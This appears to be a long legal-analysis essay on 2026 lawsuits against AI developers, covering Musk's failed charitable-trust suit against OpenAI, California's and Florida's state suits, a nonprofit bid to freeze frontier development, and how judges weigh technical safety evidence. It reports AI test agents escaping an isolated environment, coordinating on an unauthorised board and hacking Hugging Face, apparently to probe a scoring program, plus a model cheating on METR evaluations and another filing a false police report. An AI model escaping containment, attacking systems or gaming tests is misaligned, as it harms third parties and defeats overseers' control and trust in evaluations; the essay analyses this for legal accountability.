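OpenAI's argument about the UCLA gift still has some force. A federal trial judge's reading of California law does not bind the state's courts, so the next donor to sue an AI charity cannot count on the same result.

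### What the January ruling decided

OpenAI also argued that Musk had never tied his gifts to a specific purpose. A charitable trust needs a donor who intends to create one, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. OpenAI contended that a gift for a charity's general use creates no trust that a donor can enforce, and its tax filings and audited accounts had reported no restricted gifts from anyone.

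Musk replied that he had attached the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence unclear, but at that stage she had to view it in Musk's favour, so she sent the question to trial without finding that a trust existed.

Neither condition was about safety, although the founders had agreed early on that safety should be "a first-class requirement". If Musk had proved both, they still would not have helped a critic of a rushed launch. The promise of open source could even have increased the danger, since nobody can recall a published model.

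### A verdict about dates

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The judge limited testimony on AI safety, and much of the evidence concerned the founders' quarrels and the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, compared the business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

Nine jurors heard the case, but their verdict was only advisory. Claims about trusts belong to equity, a branch of law in which judges traditionally decide the facts themselves, so Gonzalez Rogers could have ignored the verdict. On May 18, 2026, the jurors found in less than two hours that both claims were filed too late. She accepted the verdict that day, and AP reports that she dismissed the claims.

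California gives a plaintiff three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk filed on August 5, 2024, so he could not sue over a breach he knew or should have known about before August 5, 2021. He argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that he had stopped his direct donations in 2017 and that the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019.

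OpenAI had good evidence on this point. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the subsidiary's terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". But there was no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the profit limits were or that OpenAI had moved nearly all its assets out of the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case over timing because the two sides' accounts conflicted.

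Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the remaining questions if they found that a claim was filed too late, so they never decided whether Musk had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Microsoft had helped. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the result "a substantive one" that exposed Musk's claims as stories. The verdict suggests that the jurors did not believe Musk about when he learned of the change, but it supports no further conclusion about OpenAI's conduct. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, fairly describes the verdict as being about timing, not purpose.

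### Whether OpenAI asked for deference

OpenAI did not rely on the business judgment rule in its October 2025 motion, its main attempt to end the case before trial. It argued that Musk could not sue, that there was no trust, that nobody had misled him and that he was too late. It did cite *Oberly*, but to dispute Musk's standing under trust law. So Gonzalez Rogers's January ruling on the trust claim dealt with standing and purpose, and she did not have to decide whether OpenAI's board deserved deference.

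Deference would also have been a poor answer to Musk's main claim. Under corporate law, the decision to create a for-profit subsidiary looks easy to defend, since the nonprofit had raised $133 million in five years and Microsoft alone offered $1 billion in 2019. A court would only need to find that the board could rationally believe the mission required that much money. But if Musk's gifts came with a binding condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit, the board had no discretion in the matter, and its need for money would not excuse breaking the condition. OpenAI's best defence was to deny that the condition existed.

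The rule would have fitted two of Musk's other claims better. He accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching their fiduciary duties to OpenAI and of self-dealing. Those claims would have led to a dispute over the standard of review, but the judge dismissed both before the parties exchanged evidence.

### The appeal

Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he sued too late. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the result created "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*), but a ruling that he sued too late doesn't create that precedent.

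He could not appeal immediately because other claims in the case were still open. Those claims are mainly about competition, such as whether OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive deals to shut out rivals like xAI. On May 19 he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of August 2026 she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle everything, so the case could end without an appeal.

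The advisory jury may complicate any appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeal judges would be reviewing Gonzalez Rogers's own findings, and Musk could argue that she was required to explain them more fully, not just adopt the jury's answer. Even if he won, the appeal court would probably send the case back for her to reconsider the timing or reach the merits, rather than decide for itself whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

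### Who could bring a timely claim

Another donor could sue, but would need better evidence than emails and conversations. The strongest would be a signed gift agreement that stated what the money was for, what OpenAI must not do with it, and who would receive it if OpenAI broke the terms. The donor would also have to prove the breach and sue within three years of learning about it. If a court treated the October 2025 restructuring as a new breach, and not as the last step of one that began in 2019, the donor would have until about October 2028 to sue over it.

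Directors of the Foundation could sue too, as the college's trustees did in *Holt*. Under *Oberly*, a director whom the others had forced out could ask a Delaware court to review their conduct, but the review would cover only harm to the charity or its beneficiaries and personal gain by the directors. A dissenting director would have access to the minutes and the committee's reports, which most plaintiffs struggle to get. She would have to show that her colleagues stood to gain personally, had failed to inform themselves, or had approved something that clearly threatened the mission.

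The attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue without a gift agreement, because enforcing charities' purposes is part of their job. Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives that state's attorney general ten years to do so. But the justices wrote in *Oberly* that an attorney general who fails to challenge a deal in effect ratifies it on the beneficiaries' behalf. OpenAI could cite this against any later challenge to the 2025 restructuring, since both officials agreed in writing not to object to it. The argument would not protect decisions made since then, such as a release that the Foundation's committee approved in 2026.

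Delaware's attorney general complained in *Oberly* that it was unfair to make beneficiaries depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The justices answered that the law plainly gave him the job of protecting beneficiaries. So a member of the public harmed by an AI model can do little under charity law except write to the attorney general. To get compensation, they would have to sue the company under other laws.

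## Which lawsuits leave the business judgment rule out?

The business judgment rule plays no part in lawsuits by outsiders, because it limits only what a company and its stockholders can claim from the company's own leaders. When an injured user, a hacked business or a state official sues, the judge asks whether the company was careless, misled people, endangered the public or broke a statute. The company can't defend itself by showing that well-informed directors chose the risk in good faith. California and Florida both sued OpenAI on such grounds in 2026, and a group of nonprofits sued five developers at once.

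### Where the rule stops

In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the California Supreme Court allowed a homeowner to sue the directors of her owners' association personally for negligence, despite their reliance on the business judgment rule. Frances T. had put up extra lights outside her home in a Los Angeles housing complex after a burglary, and the directors ordered her to remove them. She switched off her outside lights, and that night an intruder attacked and robbed her. The court reasoned that the rule protects directors who manage an organisation badly, but that everyone has a separate duty not to expose other people to an unreasonable risk of injury.

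The main argument for deference is that stockholders want boards to take risks, which does not apply to a plaintiff who never invested. An exculpation clause does not protect directors from her claims either, because it covers only their duties to the company and its stockholders. Reincorporating in Texas or Nevada would not help much, because those states' protective statutes deal with duties to the company. The law on negligence and deceptive business practices usually comes from the state where the harm happened.

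### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model in an environment that should have had no internet access. According to City & State Pennsylvania (2026), the models found a way online and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

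METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents involved, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

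The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

The agents attacked from inside a test, not through a product anyone had bought. Product liability law deals mainly with things companies sell, so it fits this incident badly. California relied on two broader kinds of law.

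### California's suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026. He had agreed a year earlier not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, but this suit does not depend on charity law, so he does not have to show that anyone betrayed the mission. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off the models it was testing, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight.

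Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that his press release gives the figure as "at least 80". According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the figure counts losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The alleged incidents include access to Australian government data and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level control of OpenAI's own critical systems.

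The state's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove deception, an attorney general has to show that the public was likely to be misled, but not that anyone lost money. A judge can test this by comparing OpenAI's statements about monitoring with its actual monitoring. Bonta says, for example, that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. A board can usually depart from its own policy without breaching any duty to stockholders, but a company may be deceiving the public if it says it follows a policy and doesn't.

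The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. To rule on that, a judge would have to weigh OpenAI's safety effort against its benefits, which the business judgment rule prevents in a stockholder's suit.

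Courts disagree about how far public nuisance reaches. In 2017 a California appeals court held three paint companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing its dangers. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to treat the marketing of opioid painkillers as a nuisance, partly because the manufacturer no longer controlled the pills after selling them. That objection is weak here, since OpenAI was running the agents on its own systems. It would be stronger against a claim about a model that criminals had downloaded.

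Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The two defendants would owe $400,000 in total if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, and $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the agents allegedly took against Hugging Face did. Counting misleading statements could produce a much larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 a violation.

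OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to blame OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said that since the attack, the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

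The later improvements could persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary. Bonta will probably respond by pointing to the company's September pause in training its most capable models, which he says lasted only from September 25 to October 1. He also accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with his September 30 subpoena by sending mostly public information and redacted messages.

Pointing to other labs' practices is a weaker defence here than it would be against a stockholder. When Shlensky sued the Cubs, the judges would not treat a failure to copy other teams as negligence. In cases about injury or damage, common practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held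 the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

No court has yet ruled on either of California's claims, according to International Business Times UK. Bonta wrote in his November 22 newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). If he can prove the warnings reached the directors, a stockholder could use the same evidence in an oversight claim.

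### The same launch under a different test

A court applying a reasonable care standard would reach a different result for the hypothetical company that cut its model's testing from eight weeks to two. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of the test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

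In the hypothetical launch, a board that counted only the company's own losses would not wait, because the extra tests would cost the company more than they saved it. But under negligence law, the $200 million that waiting would save other people on average also counts. That is twice the $100 million in lost sales, so the early launch was careless. If stockholders sued the directors over the same decision, the business judgment rule would protect them.

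Courts rarely have figures this neat, and most juries never see Hand's formula. Judges instead tell them that the company had to do what a reasonably careful company would have done. Jurors can consider how long the company had planned to test, why it stopped early, what its engineers warned about and whether its rivals did more. The directors' reasons for hurrying become part of the evidence, though a judge would hardly examine them in a stockholder's suit.

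### Florida's case and Altman's own liability

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally on June 1, 2026. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Uthmeier accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Florida prosecutors had separately opened a criminal investigation after reading chat logs between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

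In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October, eight more states sued, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values.

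In most states, an officer is personally liable to outsiders for wrongs he committed, ordered or took part in, but Altman is not liable for everything OpenAI does merely because he runs it. Under *Frances T.*, a director can also be liable for negligently failing to act on a danger that she knew or should have known about and could control. If Altman personally made a false statement about safety, or ordered a release after reading a warning that it would injure people, he could not defend himself by showing that he thought his decision was good for the company. If other managers kept the warning from him, the case against him would be much weaker.

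Bonta did not name Altman, though his complaint leaves room for 100 unnamed defendants. Some private plaintiffs have gone further than Florida. The defendants in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) include Altman, up to ten unidentified employees and up to ten unidentified investors. Investors are not responsible for a company's wrongs just because they own shares, so the plaintiff would probably need evidence that these investors took part, for instance by pressing for a release they knew was dangerous.

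An officer who loses to an outsider may still pay nothing, because Section 145 of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company cover the damages if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving the company. In a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, the company can generally cover only his legal costs, since any damages are owed to the company itself. So outsiders can sue an AI executive successfully more easily than stockholders can, but he may be less likely to pay the damages himself.

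### Users and the people around them

The family of a teenager who died by suicide brought *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI refused its safety team more testing time. If it did, the case resembles the hypothetical launch, except that the plaintiffs would not have to prove bad faith. OpenAI denied responsibility that November and blamed the boy's misuse of ChatGPT.

Such suits can push a company to change its product before any court rules. In September 2025 Bonta said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's quick response to a suit over a teenager's suicide and to other reports of harm to children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

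Another user, Michael Lines, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. Design claims can be especially hard on a company in California because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a stockholder's suit, by contrast, the plaintiff has to rebut the business judgment presumption before the directors have to justify anything. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot is a service and not a product. If the court agreed, the *Barker* test would not apply, but the negligence claims would remain.

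Someone who never used the product can also sue. In April 2026 an anonymous woman claimed that ChatGPT had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports describing her as abusive and dangerous, which he reportedly sent to her friends, family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). Her lawyers also asked the court for an emergency order (Edelson PC, *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). She faces a difficulty that a user does not, because a court must first decide whether OpenAI owed her any duty to prevent another person from harassing her.

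Juries may be willing to blame a product's design for psychological harm, as the Los Angeles jury did in the *K.G.M.* case against Meta and YouTube.

### A request to freeze development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking the broadest order anyone has requested. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that they want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. Their lawyers include Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit law group.

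Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also lists recent incidents in which models acted on their own, such as an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police. A company that has publicly warned of a danger would have difficulty arguing that it was unforeseeable.

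But a warning does not make development illegal. Companies lawfully sell dangerous products such as chainsaws and motorcycles. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* quotes Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the suit, as calling it "patently illegal" to release products that a company knows are unsafe "in any respect", which overstates the law. Bonta was more careful, saying that companies should not build or test things that can hurt people "without proper safeguards", which does not rule out dangerous products that have them.

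The nonprofits must also show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This part of the case is plausible because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time opposing an insurer's policy.

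The remedy is a bigger obstacle, because a judge would have to decide what counts as "more capable" and then supervise five of the largest AI developers, possibly for years. California judges can decline to issue such orders when they would be doing the work of a regulator or making complex economic policy. OpenAI raised a similar objection when a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company proved it had adequate safeguards. He writes in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that the company called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president. So judges can hold back here too, but they would be leaving the decision to elected officials rather than to the companies' boards.

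California's suit is more likely to produce an order because Bonta is asking for a narrower one. An order requiring secure test environments and working alarms would resemble those courts already issue to factories about leaks.

### Proof, federal law and settlement

Many people who sue for damages will lose because they can't prove causation. Suppose the owner of a small business sues the invented company after criminals use its model to break into her network. She has to show that they used that model, that they would have failed without it, and that the six missing weeks of tests would have exposed the weakness. On the company's own figures, the extra tests would have halved the chance of an incident, so half of the incidents would have happened anyway. She has to prove that the company's carelessness was more likely than not the cause. A 50% chance is not enough, so she would lose even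 though the launch was careless.

Hugging Face would find causation much easier to prove, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack and no outside criminal was involved. California law also bars a developer from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Athrappully notes. The developer can still argue that the harm would have happened anyway. A state seeking penalties or an injunction can avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation, since it does not have to trace one person's loss to one decision.

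Plaintiffs can't recover some losses in negligence, even when the cause is clear. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak sue the utility in negligence for lost income, because the leak had not injured their owners or damaged their property. If a shop sues an AI developer over a cyberattack that cost it a month of sales but damaged nothing it owns, the developer's lawyers will cite that ruling.

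Federal law could also end some of these suits, since Congress can override state law. As of mid-November 2026 Congress had not regulated AI, though Boston 25 News thought this might change after Democrats won back control. A new statute could replace the states' claims with a national standard or expressly preserve them. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September does not override state law, because it isn't binding. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post. It is a doubtful defence for a chatbot that writes its own answers, and it has little bearing on agents that break into computers.

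Most cases that survive these objections will probably settle. Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company, agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. A private settlement gives later developers no ruling on how much care is enough. But a settlement with a state often includes a court order, and a judge can punish the company for violating it. If OpenAI settled with California by agreeing to monitor its agents continuously, that promise could be easier to enforce than anything in its Preparedness Framework.

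Even suits that never reach judgment affect what a sensible board would do. By testing for six more weeks, the invented company saves $20 million of its own expected losses, plus whatever share of the outsiders' $200 million it expects to pay. The delay costs $100 million, so waiting is better for the stockholders too if the company expects to pay more than 40% of the damage it does to others. Below that share, a board that cares only about its stockholders would still launch early, and the business judgment rule would protect it. The company would also pay a smaller share of the damage in a disaster that cost more than the company was worth. Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

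## Can judges assess technical claims about AI safety?

Judges can assess most of the technical claims that a suit against an AI developer is likely to raise, because most of those claims depend on what people knew, wrote and did. Judges, like everyone else, are badly placed to decide whether a model was safe enough to release, because experts disagree about how dangerous the models are, and how much danger to accept is not a technical question.

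### Five questions, from easiest to hardest

For the hypothetical company that cut its safety testing from eight weeks to two, the easiest question for a judge is whether the board received the test results. The judge can answer it without an expert by reading the minutes, the slide deck and, if the case reaches discovery, the emails of whoever prepared the deck.

Technical claims are harder for judges to assess if managers have summarised the test results. Suppose engineers reported that a new model broke into 14 of 20 practice networks and its predecessor into 3, and a manager's slide described this as "in line with expectations". A judge can see that the slide left something out, but may want an engineer to explain how much the omission mattered.

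Deciding whether the company followed its own safety framework is a little harder. The judge needs the version in force on the day of release, the test logs and the record of who signed off. If the company promised eight weeks of testing, she can check whether the testing lasted that long. If it promised safeguards for models that give criminals "significant" help, each side will call experts on what the word means in the field. This is slow, but courts routinely interpret disputed technical terms in patents and contracts.

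How easily a court can check a company's public statements depends on how specific they are. If the company announced that it monitored every test continuously, the court can compare that statement with the company's logs. A statement that the company takes safety seriously is too vague to disprove. A claim about what the model cannot do, such as find unknown flaws in software, may require an expert to repeat the test on the same version of the model. Because developers replace models every few months, a plaintiff should ask early for an order to preserve the version at issue.

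Courts consider whether testing was reasonable in negligence suits, but the business judgment rule normally keeps that question out of suits by stockholders. A negligence plaintiff needs evidence of what other developers did, what more tests would have cost and what those tests would probably have found. In a suit against a surgeon, an expert can describe what most surgeons do, but AI testing has few settled practices, and its methods change so quickly that experts may disagree about what a careful company would have done in a particular month. An engineer's written request for more time would probably help a jury more than any expert's testimony.

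The hardest question is whether the model was safe enough. A court needs to know how likely the model was to cause harm, how bad the harm would be and how much good the model would do. It then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no expert can settle for it. Even estimating the likelihood of harm is very difficult for rare disasters. If testers run a model 30,000 times and see no dangerous failure, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. But that assumes the tests resemble real use, and after release people try things that no tester thought of. The invented company's own estimates of the chance of an incident are judgments, and a good lawyer could question the engineers who produced them at length.

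Stockholders' suits mostly raise questions about board papers and the framework. California's suit against OpenAI is largely about public statements and reasonable care. The nonprofits that want to freeze development at five companies are asking a judge to decide what is safe enough, which is one reason their case is difficult.

### Technical evidence in a merger case

The Delaware Court of Chancery has already decided whether a company followed technical rules and told the truth about it. In 2017 Fresenius, a German healthcare group, agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs. Akorn promised in the merger agreement that it was complying with drug regulations. After receiving two letters from whistleblowers, Fresenius used its right under the agreement to inspect Akorn's records and question its staff. Fresenius's lawyers and advisers found widespread problems with data integrity,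 meaning Akorn's laboratory records could not be trusted to show what its tests had found. Fresenius cancelled the deal, and Akorn sued to force the sale.

In *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018), Laster, the judge in the Meta case about diversified investors, held a five-day trial in July and ruled for Fresenius in a 246-page opinion. Compass Lexecon (2018), a consultancy that worked for Fresenius, says its expert reports covered the cost of regulatory delay and how generic drugs compete. Skadden's *Analyzing Akorn* (2018) describes the ruling as the court's first after a trial to find a "material adverse effect", a change serious enough to let a buyer cancel the deal. Laster estimated that the data problems would cost Akorn about $900 million, roughly a fifth of what its shares were worth under the deal. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in December 2018.

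Much of the case concerned honesty and record-keeping. BioPharma Dive quotes Laster's finding that Silverberg, a senior Akorn executive, had sent the drug regulator a false response, hoping that nobody would look into the company's deficiencies until after the merger closed. Brennan (2018), in *Judge Rules Fresenius was Right to Terminate Merger With Akorn*, reports that Laster also pointed to a concession by one of Akorn's own experts. Experts often narrow a technical dispute by conceding points when the other side's lawyer questions them under oath.

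An AI developer's test logs are probably no harder to follow than a drug laboratory's. But Laster had advantages that a judge in an AI case would lack. The FDA publishes detailed rules on laboratory records, and many experts have spent their careers applying them. Fresenius had a contractual right to Akorn's files and staff, while a stockholder in an AI company can usually get only board papers before discovery. Laster also had to decide only whether Akorn's promises about compliance were accurate and, if not, how much that would cost, rather than whether its drugs were safe.

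A company that buys an AI developer could negotiate the same right of access, and a hospital or bank that builds its services on a developer's model might get a weaker version. Either could then prove more easily than a stockholder could that the developer had misdescribed its testing.

### One set of tests, three answers

Even good data about an AI model can support very different conclusions. On June 26, 2026, METR (2026), the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person.

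METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In some attempts, Sol broke the rules or exploited a loophole. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the figure to more than 270 hours, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes is beyond the range where METR considers the test reliable. Excluding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks. R&D World reports that this gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

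Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves four without cheating, cheats on three and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. If the tester drops the three cheating attempts, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%, and the estimate depends on fewer tasks.

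In court, the developer's expert would choose 11.3 hours, and the plaintiff's expert would choose the highest figure she could defend. Both would be using METR's data honestly. The judge would do best to ask what the figure is supposed to prove. If the dispute is about whether Sol could do the work a customer paid for, cheating should count as failure. If it is about what Sol might do when unsupervised, the cheating may matter more than any estimate of its time horizon.

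METR had a firmer finding about the cheating itself, which it detected at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how a test's scoring program worked. A stockholder could call METR's finding a red flag. OpenAI would have trouble denying that it had seen the finding, because its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. But the stockholder would still have to show that the warning reached the directors.

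### "Cannot rule out"

Developers often describe danger in terms that don't match what a plaintiff has to prove. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). In September, OpenAI classified Astra at that level.

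A company might be unable to rule something out whether it thinks the chance is 5% or 60%. In most civil cases a plaintiff has to prove that each fact is more likely true than not, so the August statement would not prove that Astra had the capability.

In a negligence suit, she might not need to, because even a 5% chance of a very large loss can justify an expensive precaution. The statement would help her prove that OpenAI foresaw the danger. It could also help OpenAI's directors defend against a stockholder's suit, because it suggests that the company had looked for the danger and taken it seriously.

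The classification would be most useful for checking whether the company followed its own rules. If a framework requires certain safeguards once the company cannot rule out a capability, the judge only has to compare the date when the company said it could not rule out the capability with the date when it installed the safeguards, without deciding whether the model has the capability. OpenAI's framework gave a judge little to compare in September, because it still set out no safeguards for the critical level.

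### Evidence that only the developer has

Most of the evidence about a model comes from the company that built it. Outsiders can test a released model, but only the developer has the early versions, internal test results, logs and records of what its staff tried and abandoned. METR could evaluate Sol as closely as it did because OpenAI gave it the final version, another version OpenAI called "railfree", and the raw record of the model's reasoning. OpenAI also answered METR's questions about risk. If the case went to court, OpenAI's lawyers would ask METR's staff how reliable their method was, and the plaintiff's lawyers would ask whether OpenAI had altered the material before METR received it.

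Discovery solves part of this problem. A court can order a company to hand over the evidence it has, but not the results of tests that nobody ran. If a developer tested for two weeks and a plaintiff claims that six more weeks would have exposed a weakness, the plaintiff has to reconstruct the missing tests with an expert, at great expense and possibly on a model that has since changed. Negligence law usually leaves that burden on the plaintiff, though California's rule for defective designs moves part of it to the manufacturer.

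A negative test result is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that fails to break into a network may be unable to, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. A positive result is much more convincing because it shows that the model can break in. A judge who understands this difference is well equipped to read a safety report critically.

### Which experts may testify

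In federal court, the judge decides which experts a jury may hear. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the witness to be qualified and the opinion to be relevant and reliable. The Supreme Court explained the test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. A trial judge may consider whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. Since December 2023, the rule has stated expressly that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony probably meets the rule's requirements.

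METR's method would probably pass for many models, because METR publishes it and other researchers use it. For Sol, the opponent would first point to the confidence interval, which runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Chief Justice Rehnquist worried in *Daubert* that the ruling would turn judges into "amateur scientists". There is some evidence that judges are poorly prepared for that role. When Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 American state judges in 2001, only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, although most supported screening experts. But the judges answered without the help from lawyers and witnesses that they would have in a real case.

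Delaware also follows *Daubert*, but the Court of Chancery has no jury to protect from unreliable testimony, so its judges often hear the expert and then decide how much to believe.

Screening an expert is also much easier than deciding whether he is right. The trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI ended in May 2026 with a verdict that he had sued too late. His damages expert, the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan, had attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk. Wazzan based the range on Musk's share of the early donations, the stake the founders had considered giving him in 2017, his stake in xAI, and his non-financial help. OpenAI's lawyers called the method "made up".

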